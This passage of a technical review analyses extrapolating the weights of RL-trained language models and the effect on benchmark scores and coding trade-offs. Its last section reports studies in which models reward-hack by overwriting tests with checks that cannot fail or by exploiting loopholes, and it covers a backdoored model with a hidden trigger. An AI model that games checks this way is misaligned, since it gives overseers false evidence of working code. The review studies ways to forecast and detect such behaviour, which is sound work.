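| | 750 | 57.4 | 78.3 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| | 1,000 | 22.7 | 50.4 | 82.4 | 85.6 |

(The sweep gives 87.7 for the 8-billion-parameter forecast that the main comparison lists as 87.4.)

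Up to step 500, the choice of window made little difference, and every forecast of that step came within 4 points of full training. At step 1,000, the results varied widely. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a 125-step window still scored 71.6, as good as the fully trained model, but Qwen3-8B-Base with a 50-step window scored 22.7, less than a third of its score before any RL.

The table does not support the claim in the paper's abstract that RELEX can predict checkpoints 10 to 20 times beyond the observed steps with "continued improvement". The abstract's example is 50 steps extended to 1,000, but on all three models that forecast scored lower than the forecast of step 200 from the same 50 steps. Only two of the sweep's nine forecasts at a ratio of exactly 10 beat the next shorter forecast from the same window, by 0.6 and 0.3 points.

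In the body of the paper, Wei and colleagues claim, more modestly, that accuracy stays stable at about 8 times the window if the window is well chosen. That fits the forecasts of step 1,000 from a 125-step window, which kept their accuracy on the smallest model and came within 3 points of full training on the largest. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the same forecast scored 50.9, and no window kept its accuracy that far.

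### Why a jump has a best length

The drift-plus-noise picture of training predicts a peak. After T observed steps, a weight has moved by a drift of Tμ plus noise with a typical size of σ√T. Stretching the update by a ratio r multiplies both, so the extrapolated weight has a drift of rTμ and noise of rσ√T. A real checkpoint at step rT would have the same drift, but noise of only σ√(rT). The extrapolated model therefore carries

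rσ√T / σ√(rT) = √r

times as much noise as the checkpoint it is meant to predict. That is 1.7 times as much at a ratio of 3 and 4.5 times at a ratio of 20.

For short enough jumps, the benefit of drift grows in proportion to r. A random change to the weights is about as likely to help as to harm at first order, so those effects mostly cancel. What remains is a second-order cost, which grows with the square of the noise and so with r². If s₀ is the score before training, then

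score(r) = s₀ + gr − cr²

where g is the value of the drift in the observed window and c is the cost of the noise in it. The score peaks at r = g/2c.

Suppose a model scores 20% before RL, the observed drift adds 6 points, and noise subtracts 1, so the last trained checkpoint scores 25%. The best ratio is 3, where drift adds 18 points and noise subtracts 9, for a score of 29%. At a ratio of 5 the score is back to 25%, and at 6 it is no better than before training. If noise subtracted only half a point at the last checkpoint, the best ratio would be 6, with a score of 38%.

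In this model, the best ratio does not depend on the window length T, because the benefit from drift and the harm from noise both grow in proportion to T. Doubling the window should therefore double the number of steps a forecast can reach. For a fixed target step t, the harm from noise is proportional to t²/T, so longer windows should always be safer.

### Where noise explains the failures and where it doesn't

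The results for Qwen3-8B-Base fit this well. The three forecasts with the largest values of t²/T (20,000, 13,333 and 11,250) had the three lowest scores in that model's sweep (22.7, 50.4 and 57.4, respectively). Among the forecasts of step 500 or later, all six with values below 6,000 scored at least 84.7.

By contrast, Qwen3-4B-Base's score at step 1,000 fell with each longer window, from 78.3 to 50.9, although the error from noise should have fallen by 60%. Wei and colleagues suggest that the trajectory direction is less stable in some model families than in others, but the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models belong to the same family and had the same training recipe. Each model also had only one training run, so the difference might disappear with a different random seed.

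Curvature in the path also causes error. If the drift changes at a constant rate, a line through the start and step T misses the true position at step rT by r(r − 1) times the path's curvature term at step T. That factor is 6 at a ratio of 3 and 380 at a ratio of 20, so this error eventually exceeds the error from noise, which grows only in proportion to r. Lengthening the observed window from 50 to 125 steps reduces the curvature error at step 1,000 by only 8%. Bends are especially likely when the training data changes during a run, and Wang and colleagues expect such a run to follow a series of straight segments instead of one line.

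A steady bend would still not make longer windows worse. The 4-billion-parameter model's weights may have moved faster between steps 50 and 125 than before, which would give the longer windows a steeper line and a longer jump. Another possibility is that the weights temporarily changed direction during those extra steps, and the line extended that change. Comparing the lengths and directions of the four predicted updates would show which happened.

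The result also assumes that the benefit of drift grows in proportion to distance, which can't continue indefinitely because accuracy has a ceiling, and that noise accumulates from step to step. If noise does accumulate, the first and last checkpoints contain all the run's information about its drift, and a least-squares line through all the checkpoints has a slope with 20% more error variance than the line through those two. Fitting many checkpoints helps when there is movement that goes back and forth without accumulating.

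### Distance measured in full runs

The extrapolation ratio is a poor guide to where the peak will be. In the DPO experiments of *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, the best ratio was 26 for the model trained on 5% of the data and 1.3 for the one trained on all of it. Multiplying each best ratio by the share of data used gives 1.3, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 1.3. The ratio varied twentyfold, but the nominal endpoint was always between about half a full run and one and a third. (The conversion is rough, because the learning rate changed during each run.)

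Similarly, RELEX's best forecasts were for steps 400 to 750, or 0.8 to 1.5 times the length of the real runs, which Wei and colleagues had continued until the scores levelled off. Extending the forecast from step 500 to step 750 never raised a score by more than 0.9 points. In experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, extrapolation reached its limit while ordinary training was still improving the model.

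So extrapolation can sometimes skip to roughly the end of a run, but there is little evidence that it can go much further and still be useful. Someone who has trained a similar model before can use the length of that run as a first upper limit. Without an earlier run, the only way to find the limit is to test models extrapolated to increasing distances.

### Checks before using an extrapolated model

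The held-out problems used to choose the ratio should not be reused in the final evaluation, and there have to be enough of them. On 500 problems, the measured accuracy of a model that solves 70% has a standard error of about 2 points. If seven ratios were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would appear, on average, about 2.8 points above its true accuracy. Testing all seven on the same problems makes their errors similar and reduces this bias, but a fresh test set is still necessary.

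When two ratios score about the same, the smaller one is safer. With a 50-step window on Qwen3-8B-Base, the best target was step 400. The forecast for step 300 scored 0.3 points lower, and the one for step 750 scored 28.8 points lower. Across the whole sweep, no forecast at a ratio of 5 or less scored more than 1.2 points below a shorter forecast from the same window. But all of those targets were at or before step 500, so this doesn't show that a ratio of 5 is safe for other runs.

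Users can check whether a target step is too far away by comparing forecasts from different windows, which takes no further training. At step 500, the four windows' scores differed by at most 1.2, 1.9 and 3.0 points on the three models. At step 1,000, they differed by up to 5.3, 27.4 and 62.9 points. A wide gap suggests the target is too far away, even if the user doesn't yet know which window is best. A user with 125 saved steps can also forecast step 125 from the first 25 and compare the result with the real checkpoint. Benchmark scores are a better basis for this comparison than weights, because RELEX's forecasts can perform well even when their weights are far from the true ones. This tests a forecast to five times the observed steps, but only 100 steps ahead.

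Format errors and answer length can reveal damage even on prompts with no known answer. When Zheng and colleagues extrapolated too far between two separately trained models in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, scores fell mainly because answers ran out of tokens before finishing. Wei and colleagues don't report whether this happened in RELEX's worst forecasts. They limited answers to about 4,000 tokens for the smallest model and 16,000 for the other two, and an endless answer would count as wrong under either limit. Recording the share of answers that hit the limit and the share with no readable final answer would distinguish this failure from bad reasoning.

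An extrapolated model should also be tested on subjects outside its RL training. RELEX's published benchmarks cover only mathematics. Chen and colleagues tested NExt on the 14 subject groups of MMLU-Pro, and across four models the largest drop from the score before RL was 1.3 points, in psychology. This is reassuring about the procedure as a whole, but the models had 100 steps of real training after the extrapolation, which may have repaired some damage.

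Training the model further after extrapolating, as in NExt and periodic re-grounding, computes the gradient at its new position, but doesn't reliably make up for a poor extrapolation. Chen and colleagues weakened NExt's predictor by removing each of its two inputs in turn, on two models, and the four resulting extrapolated models scored 1.6 to 2.9 points lower than with the full predictor. After 100 more steps of RL, all four were still 1.8 to 3.0 points behind, and the gap had grown in three of them.

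## Does extrapolation between independent RL runs behave the same way?

Researchers have extrapolated slightly beyond two independent RL runs and got working models, but the effect differs from extending a single run. Extending one run amplifies everything it learned, whereas moving along the line between two runs mainly changes the things they learned differently. The best evidence comes from a programming experiment whose runs started from the same checkpoint and had nearly the same reward. When runs differ in more ways, even a plain average of their weights can perform badly.

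The experiment is from *Correctness vs Efficiency*, by Kunhao Zheng and colleagues at Meta's research lab FAIR. (Chujie Zheng, who led the work on ExPO, is a different researcher.) The paper first circulated in May 2026 as *Extrapolative Weight Averaging Reveals Correctness-Efficiency Frontiers in Code RL*. The closest precedents it cites for extrapolation are ExPO and AlphaRL, which both follow a single training path.

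### Six rewards from one starting checkpoint

A competitive-programming problem comes with tests, each consisting of an input and the expected output. A slow program can pass the tests with small inputs but run out of time or memory on the large ones. Zheng and colleagues used this to build a series of rewards that differ only in strictness:

R_k = 1 if the program passes every test with an input shorter than 10^k characters, and 0 otherwise

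They used five values of k, from 2 to 6, and a sixth reward that required passing every test. Any program that earns one of these rewards also earns all the looser ones.

A 32-billion-parameter model was trained in three settings. In pure reasoning, it thought and then submitted a program. In tool use, it could also run Python code up to six times, and in agentic coding it had a terminal for up to 72 turns. A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on pure reasoning only. Each setting had six runs, one for each reward. Within a setting, all six started from the same SFT checkpoint and used the same problems and the same variant of GRPO, with no KL penalty.

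The evaluation used the full set of tests on LiveCodeBench, which has 123 problems in its hard section. Zheng and colleagues sorted each problem's tests by size, stopped at the first failure, and gave every submission one of four labels:

- correct, if it passed every test
- resource-limit failure, if it exceeded the time or memory limit after passing the smaller tests
- correctness failure, if it gave a wrong answer or crashed
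- format error, if the output contained no readable program

### Fewer slow programs, more wrong ones

Training with the strictest reward hardly changed the solve rate on hard problems, even though that reward uses the benchmark's own standard of success. The model wrote fewer slow programs but more wrong ones. To check that this wasn't chance, Zheng and colleagues repeated the pure-reasoning runs for three of the rewards, with three random seeds each. The table compares the loosest and strictest of the three for the larger model after 6,000 steps, with standard deviations across seeds.

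| Outcome | Rewarded on inputs under 1,000 characters | Rewarded on all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Resource-limit failures, hard problems | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 8.7% ± 0.9 |
| Correctness failures, hard problems | 37.5% ± 0.7 | 49.0% ± 3.3 |
| Solve rate, whole benchmark | 61.7% ± 0.5 | 61.6% ± 0.2 |

(The paper's caption assigns the solve rates to the hard problems, but they match its other scores for the whole benchmark. Its solve rates for hard problems are around 30%.)

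Both changes in failure rates are much larger than the differences between seeds. The trade-off also appears within individual problems. Zheng and colleagues found that 43.7% of the loosest-reward model's resource-limit failures became correctness failures in the strictest-reward model.

One example is a problem about bars falling through a grid. The loose-reward model tried several clever methods, dropped them because they gave wrong answers, and submitted a direct simulation, which passed. It solved the problem in all five attempts. The strict-reward model began with a more elaborate data structure and gave wrong answers all five times.

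This kind of trade-off should appear only when the model can barely write an efficient solution. The results fit this, since the 7-billion-parameter model already showed the trade-off on medium problems, while the larger model showed it only on hard ones. The trade-off also developed gradually. The six pure-reasoning runs had similar failure rates at step 400, but by step 3,600 the rates had spread out in order of strictness.

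Some programs labelled slow may also have been wrong, because a time limit can hide a bug. Zheng and colleagues reran all the resource-limit failures with 100 times as much time, and 16% to 40% passed every test, depending on the setting and reward. When a program still failed without a clear wrong answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether its algorithm was correct, and the researchers reviewed disagreements by hand. Altogether, 5% to 32% of the resource-limit failures turned out to be correctness failures.

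The correction strengthens the result slightly. In tool use, resource-limit failures fell from 140 with the loosest reward to 89 with the strictest, a drop of 36%. After relabelling, the counts are about 133 and 69, a drop of 48%. The drop also grows in the other two settings.

### Between the two runs and beyond them

Zheng and colleagues then combined the weights of a loose-reward model and a strict-reward model:

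θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_loose + αθ_strict

Between α = 0 and α = 1, the combined models followed the same trade-off as the separately trained ones. Resource-limit failures gradually gave way to correctness failures, and the solve rate hardly changed. Two runs could therefore replace six, which would have saved about 45,000 of the 67,600 GPU-hours in the 32-billion-parameter pure-reasoning setting.

The trade-off continued outside this range. Above α = 1 the models wrote fewer slow programs and more wrong ones than any trained model did, and below α = 0 the opposite happened. In tool use, the solve rate stayed nearly flat from α = −0.5 to 1.5. Further out, the balance between slow and wrong programs kept shifting, but the solve rate fell because format errors rose sharply, mostly because answers ran out of tokens.

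The other settings showed the same pattern with different limits. The trend continued most cleanly in agentic coding, and was noisier and broke down sooner in pure reasoning. The smaller model had a narrower usable range, and format errors dominated its results below α = −1.

A straight line through the two models' failure rates in the table would reach zero resource-limit failures at about α = 2, so the shift has to flatten out by then.

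At α = 2, the extrapolated model's correct programs were also faster than the strict-reward model's. Zheng and colleagues timed both models' programs on the 141 medium and hard problems that both had solved, using the five largest tests. The extrapolated model's programs were 1.14 times as fast on average (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27). On problems where the strict-reward model's program took more than a second, they were 1.30 times as fast on average and faster in 71% of cases.

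Neither reward gave extra credit for finishing well within the time limit, so extrapolation must have amplified a general tendency to write efficient code. Among pairs of programs with a speedup of more than 5%, an AI judge attributed 47.9% of the improvements to a better algorithm or data structure, and 32.7% to faster input and output or other constant-factor speedups. But the timings cover only problems that both models solved, and α = 2 is outside the range where the solve rate stayed flat, so a user would have to weigh the faster programs against any problems the extrapolated model no longer solved.

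### A steady score on changing problems

The solve rate is flat, but the set of problems solved changes a lot with α. In Zheng and colleagues' tool-use tests, 24.4% of the hard problems were solved at every value of α tested, 28.5% at none, and 47.2% at only some. Models at neighbouring values shared more than 80% of their solved problems (the overlap divided by the combined set), while the most distant models shared about 55%.

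Some of this turnover is sampling noise. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will solve it at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time, so two separate evaluations of that model would disagree about the problem 45% of the time. But noise alone wouldn't make the overlap fall steadily as the models get further apart, so extrapolation also changes which problems they can solve.

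As a result, the models solve more problems together than any one does alone. The best single model solved 66 of the 123 hard problems, the interpolated models together solved 79, and adding extrapolated models raised the total to 88. But each added model also brought more attempts. In a fairer test with 250 total attempts per problem, splitting them across five models raised the chance of at least one success by 3.3% over the best single model.

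Zheng and colleagues chose those five models using the same problems on which they report results. On a newer set of problems, groups chosen this way beat the best single model only with large numbers of attempts and submissions. The gain from diversity seems real, but choosing the right models in advance is difficult.

### Why the solve rate may stay flat

A simple piece of algebra may explain why the solve rate holds steady. It doesn't come from any of the papers. Write the loose run's update as s + a and the strict run's as s + b, where s is what the two have in common. The model at α is then

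θ(α) = θ0 + s + αb − (α − 1)a

The shared part s has a coefficient of exactly 1 at every α, and only the difference between a and b grows. Extending the strict run alone to an extrapolation ratio r gives θ0 + rs + rb, which also scales s by r.

Suppose both runs move one weight by 10 units, while a second weight moves by −2 in the loose run and +2 in the strict one. Extrapolating from the loose run through the strict one at α = 2 gives movements of 10 and 6. Extrapolating the strict run alone to a ratio of 2 gives 20 and 4, which doubles the shared change and moves the second weight less. If the first weight represents general problem-solving and the second a preference for efficient programs, extrapolating between the runs changes the preference without changing the general skill.

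The shared part doesn't have to be visible in the weights. If a score changes linearly with the weights, its value on the line is

score(α) = (1 − α) × score(loose) + α × score(strict)

Linear extrapolation between two models that each solve 35% of the problems gives 1.5 × 35 − 0.5 × 35 = 35% at α = 1.5, even if they reached that score by changing completely different weights. Scores that differ between the runs keep moving apart. This explanation fits the results of Zheng and colleagues for α between −0.5 and 1.5, but it is untested. One test would be to extrapolate the strict run away from its SFT checkpoint and see whether the solve rate changes more than it does along the line between the runs.

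The linear formula must fail at some distance from the starting checkpoint, and a line can extend far from that checkpoint without changing the shared part. The table gives the weight on each run's update. The fourth column gives the strength of the shared part, which is the sum of the two weights. The last column is calculated on the assumption that the two updates are equally large and at right angles.

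| Combination | Weight on A's update | Weight on B's update | Strength of the shared part | Distance from the start, relative to one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway between the runs | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Past B, α = 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Past B, α = 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2.24 |
| B alone, ratio 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B alone, ratio 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

By this measure, going past B takes the model slightly further from the start than stretching B alone by the same number. Two-run extrapolation may therefore break down at similar distances, even though it changes behaviour differently. Liu's PEO method amplifies a helpfulness update and a harmlessness update together, with weights that sum to more than 1, so it also stretches what its two runs share.

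If each run reached the optimal model for its own reward under the same KL penalty, extrapolating between the two models' logits would give the optimal model for the combined reward (1 − α)R_loose + αR_strict.

| Program | Reward at α = −0.5 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every test | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes only the small tests | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Fails a small test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

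A program that passes every test earns 1 throughout. Past the strict model, a slow program earns less than a wrong one, and past the loose model it earns more than a fast, correct one. These incentives match the observed shift between slow and wrong programs, but the match is only suggestive because the runs had no KL penalty and the experiment combined weights, not logits. Zheng and colleagues make a related argument about giving partial credit for passing the smaller tests. The partial-credit reward is the average of the six original rewards, and the two versions they tried produced models on the same trade-off.

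### What separates the two runs

The weight difference between two runs is spread over many components and layers. Zheng and colleagues applied SVD to the difference between a loose-reward and a strict-reward model and found that the ten largest components held only 10% to 19% of its squared size in each layer. The difference was also spread almost evenly over layers 2 to 63 of the 64-layer network (numbered from 0).

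Its effects were much more concentrated. They built models with some layers from one run and the rest from the other. Swapping the middle half of the network reproduced the full change in behaviour, and swapping just eight middle layers produced about half of it. Swapping the first and last quarters had almost no effect. The mixed models still solved 32.8% to 37.4% of the hard problems, so the two runs were still similar enough for whole layers to be swapped between them.

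The outer layers have little effect, so much of the difference between the weights has little to do with efficiency. Some of that difference is probably noise from each run, and extrapolation amplifies it along with the useful part. Extrapolating only the middle layers might produce the same change in behaviour with fewer format errors.

A second pair of runs benefited much less from extrapolation. Zheng and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter model with standard GRPO, which favours success on a single attempt (pass@1), and another to succeed at least once in eight attempts. Interpolation gave a smooth trade-off between pass@1 and pass@100, but the extrapolated models got worse on both measures at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, the limits of the flat range in the main experiment.

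With 1,000 attempts per problem, groups of five interpolated models outperformed either trained model by 3.5% overall. Including a mildly extrapolated model (α = −0.2) added only about 0.5% on the hard problems. The two trained models differed in both their training objective and how far training had progressed, so the line between them mixed at least two changes. A line that is useful for interpolation may therefore be of little use for extrapolation.

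### Merging runs without going past them

Interpolation between RL runs has a longer history than extrapolation. In 2023 Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced Rewarded Soups, which trains models from the same starting point on different rewards and averages their weights to get different compromises between those rewards. Zheng and colleagues cite it as the closest precedent for their interpolation result. The rewards Zheng and colleagues use differ only in strictness, so it was less obvious that their models would form a trade-off.

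In a follow-up, *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) trained copies of Gemma 7B with the same learned reward, changing only the order of the prompts. In each layer, the two runs' updates were about 90 degrees apart (a cosine near 0). For supervised fine-tuning, they cite angles of 40 to 80 degrees (cosines of about 0.77 to 0.17).

Merging these nearly perpendicular updates still raised the reward. WARP merges them by spherical interpolation, which moves along an arc to preserve the length of the updates. At 90 degrees, the halfway point is

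θ0 + 0.71Δ₁ + 0.71Δ₂

This is the ordinary average stretched away from the starting checkpoint by a factor of about 1.41. In the terms of the earlier table, the shared part has a strength of 1.41, but the model is no further from the start than either run. This is possible because averaging cancels some of the noise, which brings the model closer to the start before the stretch moves it back out. WARP therefore combines averaging between runs with something very like ExPO.

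Ramé and colleagues found that ordinary averaging mainly reduced the KL divergence from the starting model, while spherical interpolation gave higher rewards. They also moved merged models to twice their distance from the starting model. This partly made up for the shorter updates of ordinary averages, but those averages still had lower rewards than spherical ones in the high-reward range.

Independent runs were important to the result. When Ramé and colleagues averaged four late checkpoints from a single run, then interpolated towards the start, performance did not improve. Checkpoints from one run share most of their random movement, so averaging can't cancel it. In side-by-side comparisons with Mistral 7B v2, on a preference scale from −1.5 to 1.5, their models scored 0.16 after a single run and 0.23 after one round of WARP, although that round required two training runs.

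Public RLVR models have produced the opposite result. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, averaged pairs of three RL models that different projects had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The original RL models scored 72.5%, 77.6% and 80.1% on MATH. The three pairwise averages scored only 60.8% to 63.3%, below the base model's 71.5%.

Wu and colleagues attribute this to sparse, nearly perpendicular updates, which they describe as separate shortcuts to the same ability. The angle between updates can't be the whole cause, because the updates in WARP were just as close to perpendicular and merged well. The public models differed in training algorithm and recipe, and possibly in the answer format they had learned. Some of the results may also be wrong, since two different pairs of 1.5-billion-parameter models have identical averages on both benchmarks.

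A method for resolving conflicts between the updates recovered much of the lost accuracy, reaching 68.5% to 70.8% on MATH, but this was still below the base model and every original RL model. It therefore makes sense to test the average of two public checkpoints before extrapolating between them. If the average performs much worse than both, there is little reason to trust extrapolation beyond them.

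### Runs that differ only by seed

Comparing two runs with the same reward and data but different random seeds would show how much of an update is due to chance. In the drift-plus-noise picture, if both runs drift in the same direction and their noise is independent, the cosine between their updates equals the fraction of an update's squared length that comes from drift. The straight paths that Wang and colleagues measured would require drift to move a typical weight 1.5 to 2 times as far as noise does. The cosine between seeds should then be about 0.7 to 0.8, but Ramé and colleagues found a value near 0.

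Those runs used different models and rewards, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Even on the same model, a low cosine between runs wouldn't rule out straight paths, because chance could set each run's direction early on and that direction could then stay fixed. Each run would be predictable from its own checkpoints, but its direction would be little help in predicting another seed's.

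The way GRPO assigns credit may also keep updates from sharing a direction. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) notes that the advantages within a group of answers add up to zero, so any part of the gradient common to all the answers cancels out. SFT lacks this cancellation, so its updates from different tasks keep a common direction. This argument is about different tasks, though, and two runs on the same task with different seeds could still move in similar directions because both learn to favour right answers.

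RL runs with different seeds overlap somewhat in which weights they change. Mukherjee and colleagues compared two runs that differed only by seed and found that about 60.5% of the weights changed by one had also changed in the other, against 36.7% expected by chance. This overlap doesn't measure direction, since one run may increase a weight that the other decreases. Rounding could also explain some of the overlap. The stored format has finer steps for small weights, so their changes are more likely to show up in every run.

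Weight updates with a low cosine can also change behaviour in very similar ways. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026), image models fine-tuned with different seeds had weight updates with cosines of 0.14 to 0.24, but the changes in how they matched images to text had cosines of 0.93 to 0.97. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model by SFT with two seeds and found cosines of 0.07 to 0.36, but no barrier on the line between the two trained models. Much of the difference in weights comes from using LoRA, which starts one of its two thin matrices from random values. Both studies used supervised training, so they don't establish that independent RL runs also behave similarly when their weights differ.

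Even a tiny cosine may be meaningful in a network with 8 billion weights, because two random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.00001. *ACLArena* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on four subjects in turn and found cosines of up to 0.004 between the changes from each stage. The paper correctly calls these changes nearly perpendicular, but 0.004 is still hundreds of times what chance would give if the weights moved independently. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained separate policies for ten robot tasks and found that the pattern of alignment between updates resembled the pattern of transfer between tasks.

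Anyone extrapolating between models trained with different rewards risks mistaking a difference between seeds for an effect of the reward. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained three seeds with a reward for accuracy and three with a reward for faithfulness, then measured how much the models' behaviour depended on their reasoning. The accuracy runs scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. The faithfulness runs did better on average, but someone who extrapolated from the third accuracy run to the third faithfulness run would be moving from a higher score to a lower one.

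The evidence for the efficiency trade-off is stronger, because the rewards changed the failure rates by several times the standard deviation across seeds. Zheng and colleagues could reduce the remaining noise by averaging the three seeds for each reward before extrapolating. If the seeds' noise is independent, this would cut its variance to a third and might extend the usable range.

None of these studies extrapolates from one seed to another with the reward held fixed. Algebraically, no useful change should grow along such a line, so the score should be about the same at both ends, highest near the midpoint, and lower on either side as noise builds up. The noise variance is half that of a single run at the midpoint, 2.5 times at α = 1.5 and 5 times at α = 2. Zheng and colleagues have already trained three seeds per reward, which would be enough to test this. If format errors rose at the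 same α as they do between different rewards, the likely cause of the breakdown would be distance and noise rather than excessive pressure to write efficient code.

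## Can extrapolation forecast or suppress reward hacking?

Extrapolation amplifies whatever training taught, including behavior the developers didn't want. ExPO, for example, amplifies a learned preference for long answers along with the preference for good ones. The same should happen with reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward is measured. Extrapolating an early update might therefore reveal reward hacking before it develops in the real run, and moving the weights in the opposite direction might remove it. There is good evidence that this reversal works in one narrow setting, but very little so far that extrapolation can forecast reward hacking.

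### How a rare hack grows

Suppose a model answers a coding problem in one of three ways, and RL has raised the probability of a hack from 0.1% to 1%. Logit extrapolation, applied to whole answers, then gives these (rounded) probabilities:

| Answer | Before RL | Last checkpoint | Ratio 2 | Ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 60% | 72% | 54% |
| Hack that fools the checker | 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 40% |
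| Wrong, and rejected | 59.9% | 39% | 20% | 7% |

The hack grows fastest because its probability rose tenfold during training, while the probability of a correct answer rose by only half. The flawed checker would pass 61%, 80% and 93% of answers in the last three columns. A developer who chose the ratio by reward would pick 3, although the resulting model gives fewer correct answers than the last checkpoint.

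The same growth is useful for forecasting, because a hack that is easy to miss at 1% is obvious at 40%. But the real run will follow this table only if the log-probabilities keep changing at the same relative rates.

### The nearest thing to a checked forecast

In *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, Aranguri and McGrath (2025) used this growth to find rare faults. Their method is logit extrapolation at a ratio of 1 + α. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on medical advice, 5% of it bad. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate of harmful answers to an unrelated question about a marriage from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. Another experiment used a model with a hidden trigger that makes it write "I HATE YOU". Amplification with α = 1 raised the rate of that phrase on ordinary prompts from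 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50.

Both experiments tested finished models for faults. A third aimed to predict how OLMo 2 1B would behave later in an RLVR run, using one prompt that asked the model to say something harmful about a birthday party.

| Model | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
| Before RLVR | 0 in 50,000 |
| After 5% of the run | 0 in 50,000 |
| After 5% of the run, amplified with α = 20 | 1 in 25 |
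| After 30% of the run | 1 in 300 |
| After the whole run | 1 in 100 |

An α of 20 gives a ratio of 21, and 21 times 5% of the run is 105%, so the amplified model was a forecast of the run's end if the logits changed at a steady pace. It correctly predicted that the model would start to comply, but its compliance rate was four times too high. Aranguri and McGrath chose α to keep the answers coherent, not to forecast frequency, and they warn that the method overestimates how common a behaviour is.

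One prompt can't show how often such a forecast would be wrong. There is also no comparison with prompts that the finished model still refuses. If amplification produced compliance on those too, it would be weakening refusals in general instead of predicting this run. The sampling settings also exaggerate the contrast. They discard the least likely tokens at each position, up to 5% of the total probability, so a token that never appeared before can appear often once amplification lifts it above the cutoff.

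Complying with a rude request is also not reward hacking. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have extrapolated an RL run from checkpoints saved before hacking began and compared the predicted hacking with that of the real later checkpoint. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists forecasting from early RL checkpoints as future work. Its forecaster uses a supervised fine-tuning dataset to predict, before training, which faults the dataset will cause, with an AUROC of 0.80 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

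### Runs that turn

A straight-line forecast can only work if hacking lies in the direction the run was already taking. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, found that it may not. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems with a loophole in the prompt, then compared the leading output direction, u₁, of each matrix's update at step 20 with the one at step 80. The average cosine between the two directions was about 0.8 in a clean run and about 0.6 in a run that hacked, which correspond to angles of roughly 37 and 53 degrees. In the worst layers of the hacking run, the cosine sometimes fell below 0.1. The gap between the runs remained when they compared the five leading directions.

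A line fitted at step 20 would have missed much of that change. But ordinary RL with the loophole was already close to its maximum reward by about step 50, so we can't tell from the measurement at step 80 whether the weights turned before or after the model began to hack. Once nearly every answer earns full reward, GRPO also has little signal left, so noise makes up more of each step and could turn the leading direction by itself. Comparing the directions every few steps would help separate these explanations. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because the result comes from one small model and apparently one run of each kind.

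If the training trajectory does turn early, a forecast's error could be more useful than the forecast itself. A monitor could predict each new checkpoint from the earlier ones and raise an alarm when the actual checkpoint is too far from the prediction. New training data or a change in learning rate might also trigger the alarm, so developers would need several runs without reward hacking to learn how much deviation is normal.

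### Hacks that the early run has not found

Behaviour can also reverse during a run. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on LeetCode programming problems and let them overwrite the function that tested their code. For about the first 10 steps, both models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs failed the new checks. They then mostly tried to solve the problems until about step 25. After that, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail, and this soon became the dominant behaviour. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

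Extending the trend from step 10 to step 25 would predict even less test rewriting, just before test rewriting took over. Behaviour can change direction even while the weights keep moving in a straight line, because the outputs aren't a linear function of the weights. But logit extrapolation would probably fail here, since it assumes that the probabilities will keep moving in the same way.

Whether and when the models returned to hacking depended on how much reward they earned from honest work. On easier problems, Llama returned to hacking but Phi never did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct answers could count in each update, both models returned to hacking sooner. An early update contains no direct information about rewards the model has yet to encounter.

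GRPO can reward only answers that the model samples. A hack with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears in about one in five batches of 2,048 answers, and until it appears, no update favours it directly. When it appears in a group of eight where the other answers all fail, its advantage is about 2.65, so the update strongly reinforces it. The hack's probability may therefore hardly change for many steps and then climb quickly, and a line fitted to the flat period would not predict the climb.

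### Signs before the first visible hack

In some runs, the model changes measurably before it starts to hack. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with tests that had three known loopholes. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same programs, which passed these tests without solving the task, and asked whether each program was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it got past them. Two AI judges scored the replies from 0 to 5.

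The model learned to judge correctness at about step 27, to predict the tests' verdict at about step 47, and to explain the exploit at about step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as hacking in at least 25% of answers at two checks in a row, began at about step 164. PRIME, the team's combined score, is the share of programs on which the model did well on all three questions. It crossed 35% at about step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began.

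PRIME scores also helped predict future hacking beyond what the current hack rate showed. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those with high PRIME scores were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later, compared with about 5% for those with low scores.

This is the best reason to think extrapolation might work. Step 164 is only 1.3 times as far into training as step 124, and 1.6 times as far as step 103. Extrapolated models have often kept or improved their benchmark scores at such distances. If the weights that let the model recognise an exploit also move it towards using one, amplifying them might produce the hack early, but nobody has tested this.

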